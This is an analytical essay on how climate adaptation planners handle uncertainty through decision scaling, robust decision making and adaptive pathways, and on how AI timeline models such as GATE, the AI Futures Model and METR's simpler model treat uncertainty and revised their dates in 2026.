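
### Low-regret measures

In *Robust adaptation to climate change*, the paper with the pyramid, Wilby and Dessai (2010) start from the harm that weather already does. Projections for one river may include both much more water and much less, so a town that builds for a single projection may well build the wrong thing. Wilby and Dessai would have its planners first look for measures that reduce the harm from the droughts and floods it already has, then check whether those measures would still work in a range of future climates. Planners call such measures low-regret because the town loses little by taking them, whatever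 the future climate.

Repairing leaking water pipes is a typical example. It saves water even if rainfall stays the same, and that water is worth more if rainfall drops. By contrast, most of the money spent on a large dam for a drier climate is wasted if the climate turns wetter.

*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (Hallegatte, 2009) lists five ways to make investments less dependent on projections. Planners can choose measures that pay off even without climate change, prefer reversible options, buy safety margins, use institutions and long-term planning instead of building structures, and make shorter commitments. Safety margins are often cheap to add at the start. Installing a wider drain while the trench is open costs little more and can avoid the large expense of digging up the street again in 30 years.

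Cheap measures may run out, however. If a city's reservoir could fail in a hot, dry climate, the city must eventually decide whether to build another. To decide, it needs to know which climates would cause its current reservoir to fail.

### Decision scaling

In *Decision scaling*, Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012) developed a method for decisions of this kind and tried it on a simplified version of the reservoirs that supply Boston. They assumed that the city uses all of the 300 million gallons (1.1 billion litres) a day that the system can safely deliver. Real demand was well below that, so their results are not a forecast for Boston.

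Analysts and the people who depend on the system first choose a measure of performance and the threshold at which they would have to act. For a proposed project, the threshold could be the point where benefits equal costs. For the reservoirs, Brown and colleagues used reliability, the share of the time the system delivers all the water the city needs, and set the threshold at 95% because that is a typical planning target.

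The analysts then stress-test a model of the system under a very wide range of climates, before considering how likely each one is. Brown and colleagues generated 50,000 years of artificial inflows and cut them into 1,000 periods of 50 years. The average inflow in a period explained 98% of the variation in reliability, so other features of the inflows hardly mattered.

That result let them replace the chain of models with a response function, a formula that calculates reliability directly from changes in average temperature and rainfall. Reliability stayed high for most combinations but fell steeply when large warming came with little extra rain, because more water evaporates before it reaches the reservoir. The 95% line separates the combinations where the city can leave the system alone from those where it should act.

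Brown and colleagues used climate projections only at this point. They took 39 projections, all for the same emissions scenario, and counted how many fell in the failure region. In each of four periods up to 2100, fewer than 15% did (about five of the 39 at most), and they concluded that the projections gave no reason for immediate action.

The worst cases combined moderately high warming with little extra rain, and the hottest runs were not among the failures. Planners often treat the runs with the most extreme temperature and rainfall as the limits of what could happen. Here, that approach could have missed the climates that harm the reservoirs most.

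In slides on the method, Brown gives further reasons for leaving the projections until last. Modellers did not design them to find weak points, and biases in the projections may hide some risks. Analysts doing a top-down study also have to choose an emissions scenario and a downscaling method before they know whether the choice affects the decision.

### A worked stress test

In a smaller example with invented numbers, a town has a reservoir that refills every year and cannot carry water over to the next. The river brings an average of 10 million cubic metres a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 million, and the town needs 6.5 million. Each degree of warming cuts the average inflow by 4% of today's value, and each 1% change in rainfall changes it by 2%. The town wants enough water in at least 95% of years.

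With 3 °C of warming and unchanged rainfall, the average inflow falls to 8.8 million cubic metres. That is 2.3 million, or 1.53 standard deviations, more than the town needs. If inflow follows a bell curve, the river brings enough water in 94% of years. The table gives the same calculation for 20 climates.

| Change in rainfall | 1 °C warmer | 2 °C warmer | 3 °C warmer | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
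| +10% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| +5% | over 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 0 | 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| −5% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 73% |
| −10% | 77% | 68% | 58% | 47% |

Ten of the 20 climates fail the test. That says nothing yet about the chance of failure, because the planner chose the grid.

The town is considering a second reservoir and consults two groups of climate models, with ten runs each. On average, the dry group projects 3% less rain and the wet group 7% more.

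| Rainfall and warming | Runs in dry group | Runs in wet group | Reliability now | Reliability after repairing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5%, 1 °C | 1 | 0 | 92% | 98% |
| −5%, 2 °C | 4 | 0 | 87% | 96% |
| −5%, 3 °C | 1 | 0 | 81% | 94% |
| 0, 2 °C | 2 | 0 | 96% | 99% |
| 0, 3 °C | 2 | 0 | 94% | 99% |
| +5%, 2 °C | 0 | 3 | 99% | over 99% |
| +5%, 3 °C | 0 | 3 | 99% | over 99% |
| +10%, 3 °C | 0 | 2 | over 99% | over 99% |
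| +10%, 4 °C | 0 | 2 | over 99% | over 99% |

The existing system fails in eight of the ten dry runs and in none of the wet ones. The two groups of runs support opposite choices, so the planner can't decide.

Now suppose the town repairs its leaking pipes and needs only 5.5 million cubic metres a year. This saves a million cubic metres, as much as 5% more rain would bring, so each row of the first table takes the values of the row above it. Only one of the ten dry runs still fails, and no wet run does. The two groups' rainfall projections differ as much as before, but in most runs of both groups the town is now better off without the second reservoir.

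### The upper Great Lakes

The International Joint Commission, which the United States and Canada set up to manage the waters they share, used similar methods on a much larger system. It regulates the flow out of Lake Superior through the St. Marys River, the only point upstream of Niagara Falls where people can control the level of the Great Lakes. The rules then in force, called Plan 1977A, dated from 1990, and nobody had tested them against a changed climate. The International Upper Great Lakes Study's *Lake Superior Regulation* (2012) describes the search for better rules.

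Experts on each of six interests, including shipping, hydropower and ecosystems, defined three zones of water level. Zone A was tolerable, zone B caused reversible harm, and zone C caused severe, long-lasting or permanent harm. For the lake sturgeon, an endangered fish, zone C began when the average June flow in the river stayed below 1,700 cubic metres a second for five years in a row, which would damage its spawning ground.

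The study then used 13 sequences of water supply, selected from hundreds of candidates. Some came from historical records, some from climate models, and some from a statistical generator that had produced much wetter and drier periods than any on record. They covered four scenarios: a climate like the past, one that changes in an unclear direction, a drier one and a wetter one. The board would endorse a plan only if it did as well as any other in all four, so the board didn't have to agree on which was most likely.

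Engineers wrote more than 100 plans, and the board used a series of practice decisions to narrow them down to one. In most conditions, the chosen plan hardly differs from the old one. About two-thirds of the time, Lake Superior's level is within 2.5 cm of what it would have been under the old plan. The economic gain is on the order of a million dollars a year, which is within measurement error.

The plans differed most in the driest sequence, which extended the recent decline in water supply. Under Plan 1977A, the lake dropped below its natural outlet in the 91st year and water stopped flowing out, which would have threatened to close the shipping locks and power plants. The new plan kept the lake 26 cm higher and the river flowing. The level at which the flow would stop is uncertain because the outlet has not been mapped precisely, but Plan 1977A clearly carried the greater risk.

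The study also found that no plan could do much. To narrow the range of levels on Lake Michigan-Huron by 28 cm, operators would have to let Lake Superior's range grow by 1.33 m. Some of the wettest and driest sequences pushed Lake Superior outside its legal limits under every plan. The board therefore also recommended continued monitoring and regular reviews of the risks.

According to the International Joint Commission's *Lake Superior Regulation Plan 2012*, the commission approved the new plan in July 2014, and it took full effect in January 2015. High water soon followed. A news release carried by SooToday reported that Lake Michigan-Huron was 52 cm above average one January. The operators had received permission to depart temporarily from the plan because of the high water and to allow maintenance at the power plants. When the study began, levels had been low since the mid-1990s and many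 climate models projected a slight further decline in supply, so a plan tested only against those conditions would not have been tested against high water.

### Robust decision making

Decision scaling is usually used to test whether one system meets a threshold. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, compares several options across hundreds or thousands of futures. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse an option performs in a given future than the best option for that future.

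In the town's case, with invented costs in millions of dollars, the comparison might look like this:

| Option | Wet future | Dry future | Very dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 150 | 110 |
| Repair leaks | 5 | 5 | 55 | 15 |
| Build second reservoir | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Repairing leaks is the best choice only in the dry future, but it is never more than $15 million worse than the best choice. The analysts can see this without assigning probabilities to the futures. They then search the runs for conditions the bad outcomes share, change the option to handle those conditions, and test it again.

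In 2010, Lempert and David Groves reported testing the long-term water plan of Southern California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency against hundreds of futures. The plan did badly when three things coincided: much less rain, a larger loss of imported water than expected, and less rain seeping into the ground. Letting the agency revise the plan as conditions changed removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Combining those revisions with early expansion of groundwater storage and water recycling removed more than 80%.

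A planner who can estimate the probabilities well has less use for this method. Ranger (2010), in slides on adaptation decisions, recommends calculating expected value when the probabilities are known, using robustness when the information has gaps, and using measures such as scenario analysis and building resilience when there is hardly any information.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways add time to the comparison. Planners work out how much change each measure can withstand and which measures could replace it at that limit, then map the possible routes. They carry out the first measure now and agree on a trigger, an observed change that prompts them to prepare the next one. AI policy could also use such triggers.

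A trigger must leave enough time to build. Suppose a sea wall can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise and its replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, it will rise by 20 cm during construction, so the town must commit to the replacement by the time the rise reaches 30 cm. At 15 mm a year, it must commit by 20 cm. The method therefore still depends on a forecast, but only of the next 20 years.

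The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from tidal floods. The plan assumes about 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, but its options can cope with up to 2.7 m. The agency chose to maintain and improve the existing defences first, and to decide around mid-century whether to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier. Meanwhile it monitors the sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators. After a review in 2023, it brought forward the raising of defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision about the barrier to 2040, without having to start the plan again.

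### Thresholds and models of the system

All three methods need a working model of the system, and decision scaling also needs a threshold, which people may not know or may disagree about. In the worked example, lowering the required reliability from 95% to 90% would reduce the failures among the ten dry runs from eight to five before any repairs. The Great Lakes study was also sensitive to thresholds. A difference of 2.5 cm could put one plan in zone A and another in zone B, so the board found costs and benefits more useful than zones for every interest except ecosystems. Analysts can reduce the problem by publishing the whole response function so that readers can try other thresholds.

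The model can also be too simple. Brown and colleagues expect it to fit poorly for short floods in small river basins, where local weather matters more than the average climate. They argue that if performance depends only weakly on climate statistics, no other method of climate analysis is likely to work, and the planner at least finds this out before paying for projections. The first claim goes too far, because a storyline about a single storm can still help an engineer.

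In 2012 Brown and colleagues had not yet demonstrated the method on a complex system with several measures of performance. *Linking climate projections to performance* (2014) applied it to such a system, a large urban water system in Australia, using a threshold that combined several criteria and including uncertainty about future demand as well as climate.

### Hazards nobody tested

A stress test covers only the hazards its designers thought to vary. The Boston example varied average temperature and rainfall, but kept year-to-year variability and the tendency of dry years to follow one another at their historical values. Longer droughts could make the reservoirs fail even if average rainfall stayed the same. In the worked example, for a town with 2 °C of warming and unchanged rainfall, raising the standard deviation of the inflow from 1.5 to 2 million cubic metres lowers reliability from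 96% to 91%, but the grid would still show that climate as safe.

Planners can vary more quantities, but adding five levels of variability would increase the number of climates from 20 to 100. Somebody must also think of the right quantity to vary. The Great Lakes study also lacked data on damage just above the usual flood level, because floods had not reached that land. Brown and colleagues recommend planning for the remaining risk, for example by preparing for droughts that last several years and watching whether an unlikely projection becomes more likely.

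A top-down study also has gaps, because it covers only the climates its models produce. Ekstrom et al. (2013) compared the strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches using three water-risk assessments, and concluded that closer integration with the social and physical sciences would make assessments more robust.

### Probabilities at the last step

Decision scaling still has to address probability, but at a later stage. Brown and colleagues counted each of their 39 runs as equally likely, an approach called "model democracy" that the IPCC had to abandon when too many models projected too much warming. They also used a single emissions scenario.

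Asking only which outcome is more likely also ignores the stakes. Suppose the second reservoir costs $40 million and would prevent all losses from shortages. If shortages would cause $50 million in losses, building pays only if the chance of an unacceptable climate is above 80%. If they would cause $600 million in losses, perhaps because a large factory would close, a 7% chance is enough. After the repairs, one in ten of the dry runs fails and none of the wet ones do, so at $600 million the two groups again support opposite choices. Brown and colleagues read a chance just under 15% as favouring no action "by a wide margin", but it could also justify spending a lot if the potential losses were large enough.

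Brown and colleagues answer that their figures are subjective weights for ranking risks, which planners shouldn't take for the true odds. A later chapter, *Decision Scaling (DS)*, treats climate information as a "sensitivity factor" in the last stage. Because the weights come last, anyone can replace one set of projections with another and see whether the decision changes. The town needs to know only whether the chance of failure is above or below 7%, which is easier to judge than a full probability distribution. If the estimate is close to 7%, though, the planner again faces all the difficulties with ensembles.

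### Who uses these methods

Several agencies have turned the approach into guidance. The World Bank's guidebook, *Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design* (Ray and Brown, 2015), sets out a decision tree for choosing and sizing water projects. UNESCO's guide, *Climate Risk Informed Decision Analysis (CRIDA)* (Mendoza, Jeuken and colleagues), was written mainly by people from the US Army Corps of Engineers and Deltares, a Dutch research institute. The guide's contributors include Casey Brown and Marjolijn Haasnoot, a leading researcher on adaptive pathways.

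Moody and Brown (2013) continued the work on the Great Lakes in *Robustness indicators for evaluation under climate change*, using decision scaling to measure how robust different plans for the lakes are. Brown (2019) still used the Great Lakes study as an example, in slides that plot many climate models' projections of the change in Lake Superior's water supply by 2050 on a scale from a 30% fall to a 22% rise.

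A guidebook shows that an agency recommends a method, but not that projects that use it turn out better. Nobody will know that for decades, because the drought or flood that would test a new reservoir may not come until long after it opens.

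## How AI timeline models handle uncertainty

AI forecasters learn whether their forecasts were good much sooner than a water agency, which may wait decades. One prominent group revised its dates three times in 2026. The models behind such dates differ in which steps of the cascade they include and in how they treat uncertainty about each step.

Epoch AI's GATE models the path from investment to world output. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on how AI speeds up AI research. The group had earlier published *AI 2027* (April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight.

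| Link | GATE | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money to compute | Calculated inside the model | Projected path | Projected path |
| Research to better algorithms | Preset values | Sampled | Starting speed fixed, later returns sampled |
| Effective compute to automation | Preset thresholds | Sampled, by way of time horizon | Sampled, without time horizon |
| Automation to world output | Preset values | Left out | Left out |

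### Thresholds and presets in GATE

GATE uses three numbers to turn effective compute into automation. The starting share of automated tasks, f₀, is set so that the model's spending on compute matches today's. T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task. The gap G is the number of powers of ten between T and the level at which automation starts to rise. Between those levels,

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + G) ÷ G

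where C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI system. In the earlier example, with thresholds of 10³² and 10³⁶ effective FLOP, T is 10³⁶ and G is 4. If T were 10³⁸ instead, a C of 10³⁴ would leave the share at its starting value rather than halfway to full automation.

Users of GATE can set its inputs by hand or choose a preset with values at the median, 5th or 95th percentile of published estimates. Each preset produces a single path with no probability attached, so GATE's results are more like emissions scenarios than a probabilistic projection. The preset with every input at its 95th percentile combines extreme values, so the resulting path may have a probability well below one in 20.

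Some of the ranges are very wide. GATE's substitution parameter ρ, which describes how easily plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others, runs from −5 to −0.2. If AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and no workers moved to the other tasks, the economy's combined labour input would, by GATE's formula, grow 1.08-fold at ρ = −5 and 7.6-fold at ρ = −0.2.

Other ranges may be too narrow. Epoch AI calls its limit on how far algorithms can improve highly speculative and gives three rough arguments for it. A comparison with image-recognition systems suggests about a 10¹⁰-fold improvement, a comparison with the human brain about 10¹²-fold, and an extension of the historical trend about 10⁴-fold. The range Epoch AI offers users stops at 10⁸, below two of these three estimates.

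GATE normally assumes that a single planner makes all the economy's investments and knows the automation curve in advance. An optional add-on makes the planner, who stands in for investors, unsure of the curve. In an invented example, the planner gives a 40% chance to a curve that reaches full automation, 30% to one that levels off at 70% of tasks, and 30% to one that levels off at 40%. All three curves are identical up to 40%, and the higher two are identical up to 70%. Once AI can do more than 40% of tasks, the planner rules out the lowest curve, and the chance of full automation rises to 57%. Once AI can do more than 70%, it rises to 100%.

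Epoch AI's add-on is useful for studying how investors' doubt delays investment. It can't show how likely full automation is, because it always treats the curve that reaches 100% as the true one, whereas in reality progress might stop at 70%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that varying the parameters cannot fix the model's structural simplifications. For example, the model could predict automation too early because it leaves out data shortages, and it could underestimate economic growth because it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, such as medicine or materials.

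### From time horizon to an automated coder

The milestone at the centre of the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The December 2025 version estimates the date in four steps:

1. Take the time horizon of the best current AI systems and how fast it is doubling.
2. Guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.
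3. Work out how much effective compute that time horizon requires.
4. Project effective compute year by year from chips, research staff and the help that AI itself gives researchers.

A computer repeats the calculation many times with different parameter values. Later stages estimate how quickly AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI that also matches the best human researcher at this skill is called a Superhuman AI Researcher, and at that point human researchers are obsolete.

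The uncertainty begins with the first step, measuring current time horizons. Cotra reports that METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam also questions whether the measure matches real work. At 80% reliability, the time horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

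The second step is a guess with little evidence behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the model's developers, wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at the same pace.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It gives some parameters correlated values, because an AI that improves quickly at coding will probably improve quickly at research taste too. Runs that start fast therefore tend to finish fast. AI's later self-improvement accelerates at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of runs that reach a slightly stronger coding milestone in 2027. Drawing the parameters independently would have hidden this connection. Kokotajlo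 is not sure the connection is right, because a later start would leave companies with far more chips for AI to use.

The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. Eli Lifland, another of the developers, chose parameters that gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The IPCC did something similar when it kept its models' 90% range but called it only "likely". Lifland only moved dates later, while Kokotajlo kept the median and widened the range on both sides.

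In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that new evidence should reduce its uncertainty on average, but could increase it if the milestone came to look more distant. By then, compute and research staff would be growing more slowly, which would spread the possible dates over more years.

### When each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs than the last. Kwa's note reports that this parameter alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the date was 2029 if each doubling needed less effective compute than the last and 2034 if they all needed the same amount.

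A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. If d is not 1, then n doublings take

4 × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d) months

and if d is 1 they take 4 × n months.

| Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter (months) | All equal (months) | Each 10% longer (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
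| 10 | 26 | 40 | 64 |
| 15 | 32 | 60 | 127 |
| 20 | 35 | 80 | 229 |

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Going from ten doublings to twenty makes the required time horizon about 1,000 times longer but adds only nine months. Likewise, if twenty doublings are needed, a forecaster who overestimates AI's current time horizon 1,000-fold will forecast a date only nine months too early.

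In 2025, the blogger titotal and Peter Johnson objected that the assumed shape of the time-horizon curve in the AI 2027 forecast largely determined the result, whatever the other inputs. Lifland's group defends the shape by arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it gives little indication of when. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the faster growth since 2024 was probably not the start of the bend, because other benchmarks had sped up too and reinforcement learning seemed a likelier cause.

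With parameters at their medians, switching the AI 2027 model from accelerating to steady doubling moved its date from January 2027 to September 2028. Lifland had not relied on the model alone, and gave a median of 2030 when the model's output was December 2028.

Sampling the other inputs would not have exposed the problem. If the next doubling in the simplified calculation takes three to five months and 8 to 12 doublings are needed, the total is 17 to 36 months when each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 34 to 107 months when each is 10% longer. A modeller who assumes only one of these shapes will miss most of the other range, however many draws they run.

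The AI Futures Model lets users vary the difficulty parameter, which turns part of this structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. But it still assumes a constant ratio between doublings. Growth could instead speed up once, when companies find a new training method, and later return to its old pace.

The AI Futures Project found larger structural errors when it rebuilt its model in 2025. With median parameters, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year each of this delay comes from new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and including the compute that experiments need. The remaining two years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it reaches the milestone. In the old model, the project had implicitly assumed that better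 algorithms never get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from partly capable AI.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle how difficult each doubling is, so the simpler model leaves it out. Its two equations, slightly rearranged, are

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, L the number of human researchers, C compute, and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f is half. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and compute helps, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so at 99% automation there are 100 times as many researchers for each remaining task. f never reaches 100%, and nothing in the equations makes the time horizon infinite.

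The parameter v sets how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. By the second equation, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5 and about 240 million times as much if it is 4.2. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, its assumed rate in early 2026, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years, respectively.

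Kwa's model gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. In a sensitivity analysis, Kwa varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random. Larger values of β and 1/v delayed the date most, and the other parameters made only a modest difference. A β of 0.9 gave 2034, and only a 1/v above 3.6 pushed the date into 2036. Kwa thinks a date after 2036 would require high values of both. The balance between labour and compute had little effect, because both grow fast.

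Kwa's two main unknowns are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do. The model samples values for the second, but it fixes the rate of algorithmic progress in January 2026 at fivefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose proportional model calculates the rate from compute alone, could only place it between about 2-fold and 37-fold a year. If growth stayed constant and 1/v were in the middle of its range, going from 50% to 99% automation would take roughly 8 years at the bottom of their interval, 5 years at Kwa's value and 3 years at the top.

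The simpler model's range is therefore too narrow even for the unknowns Kwa lists. As with variance splitting in climate projections, an input held fixed adds nothing to the spread. But the true effect may be smaller than this calculation suggests, because algorithms may have improved more slowly than Kwa assumes. In that case, less effective compute produced the automation seen so far, and each further increase should bring more automation.

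Each parameter is drawn independently from a triangular distribution, which gives no chance to values outside its limits. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Lifland, using the more complex model, had just put a 10% chance on the Automated Coder arriving after 2085. Most of that difference comes from how seriously each forecaster takes the possibility of a wall, which neither model simulates.

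Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this probably isn't feasible. The model mainly describes the effect of automation on AI research, and there was very little automation before 2025.

### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved mostly in one direction during 2026. They refer to two different milestones, so the table's last two rows are not directly comparable with the first two.

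| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April shift mainly to faster progress in coding. Because of METR's new task set and newly tested models, Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

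In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon, partly because people disagreed so strongly about the shape of its curve. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed (uplift minus 1) at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so this method depends much less on how the milestone is defined than the time horizon method does.

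The date depends heavily on today's uplift. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, which would move the date to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would move it to spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the AI Futures Project based all three on the same people's guesses and the same model of how AI speeds up research. It acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, as it is when climate models share code. Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply.

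The group also checks its old scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The pace estimate depends on the averaging method. Their first analysis gave 58–66% averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions.

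### Filtering the runs

The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that progress had almost doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

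The forecasters then kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Runs that also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because this implied slower growth between May and November. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, Anthropic's automation levels and staff reports of AI's help gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

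Climate scientists filter runs in the same way when they keep only the emulator settings that reproduce past warming. But they match more than a century of temperatures, while the AI forecasters matched one or two recent numbers that are uncertain. According to 新智元's Chinese-language article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be from about 1.1 to 2.5. If AI caused less than half of the increase in the central estimate, as Karthik Tadepalli calculated from Anthropic's research compute, its contribution would be below 1.45.

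Filtering also leaves the model's equations unchanged. If an event happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, the event may have been a rare outcome or the model may be wrong. Filtering alone can address only the first possibility. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure, but could not reach strong conclusions in the time they had.

Other forecasters moved their dates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

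Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step in the forecast, from faster AI research to expert-level ability in other fields. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The AI Futures Model treats this as one more milestone that faster AI research will reach. People who expect a longer wait usually think progress in other fields depends on things AI research can't speed up much, such as collecting data. METR's report on Anthropic provides evidence only about AI research, so it can't settle this disagreement. The AI Futures Project itself had described the model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

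## Which climate practices AI forecasters could adopt

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks climate change is fundamentally better suited to grounded quantitative modelling than AI is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, likens AI forecasting to climate projection in its early days. The comparison takes up only a few lines, and language models drafted most of the review under researchers who directed and checked the work. Both views could be right, because Lifland's is about the subject and the review's is about the maturity of the field.

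### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The first link is about equally solid in both chains, because modellers can count chips and power stations much as they count tonnes of coal. The AI chain then weakens quickly. Sarma and colleagues rate several kinds of evidence by their consistency and independence. They rate compute trends and investment high, scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models with more compute and data) medium, and specific arrival dates and economic forecasts low.

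The climate chain is also weakest at the end, where estimates of the damage from 3 °C of warming differ by a factor of 17. But in the middle of the chain, the balance of energy entering and leaving the Earth limits how much a given forcing can warm it. No comparable physical law limits what an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. In this respect, AI forecasters are more like the economists who estimate climate damage than the physicists who estimate warming.

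A degree Celsius also means the same now as in 1990, but AI forecasters have no measure that stable. Their forecasts depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On one exam covering 57 subjects, the best model scored about 43% in 2020 and 86% in 2023, close to human experts, and after that the exam could hardly distinguish the leading models.

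Another difference is that AI speeds up its own development. Climate modellers can learn a lot without modelling how climate damage affects emissions, but forecasters who ignore AI's help with AI research leave out much of what people want to know.

AI forecasts, like emissions forecasts, can influence what they forecast, but they may make it more likely rather than less. A forecast of rapid AI progress may attract the money that brings it about. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which companies turned into a shared plan. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Saffron Huang raises a stronger objection in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, where she calls trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Reporting separate results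 for each policy would help with this problem too.

Sarma and colleagues are right that AI forecasting has few independent teams and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce its influential models. Their comparison with fields whose events are too rare for regular feedback is less convincing. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, but test scores, time horizons and spending change every few months, so forecasters can regularly check their predictions of these measures.

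AI forecasters can improve by checking their predictions against results, which climate modellers cannot do with temperature projections for 2100. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-term questions) both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

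### Shared scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the closest thing to a common set of AI scenarios. It describes five scenarios that all government departments can use as a baseline. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. They left out any action by the UK government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways leave out climate policy for a similar reason.

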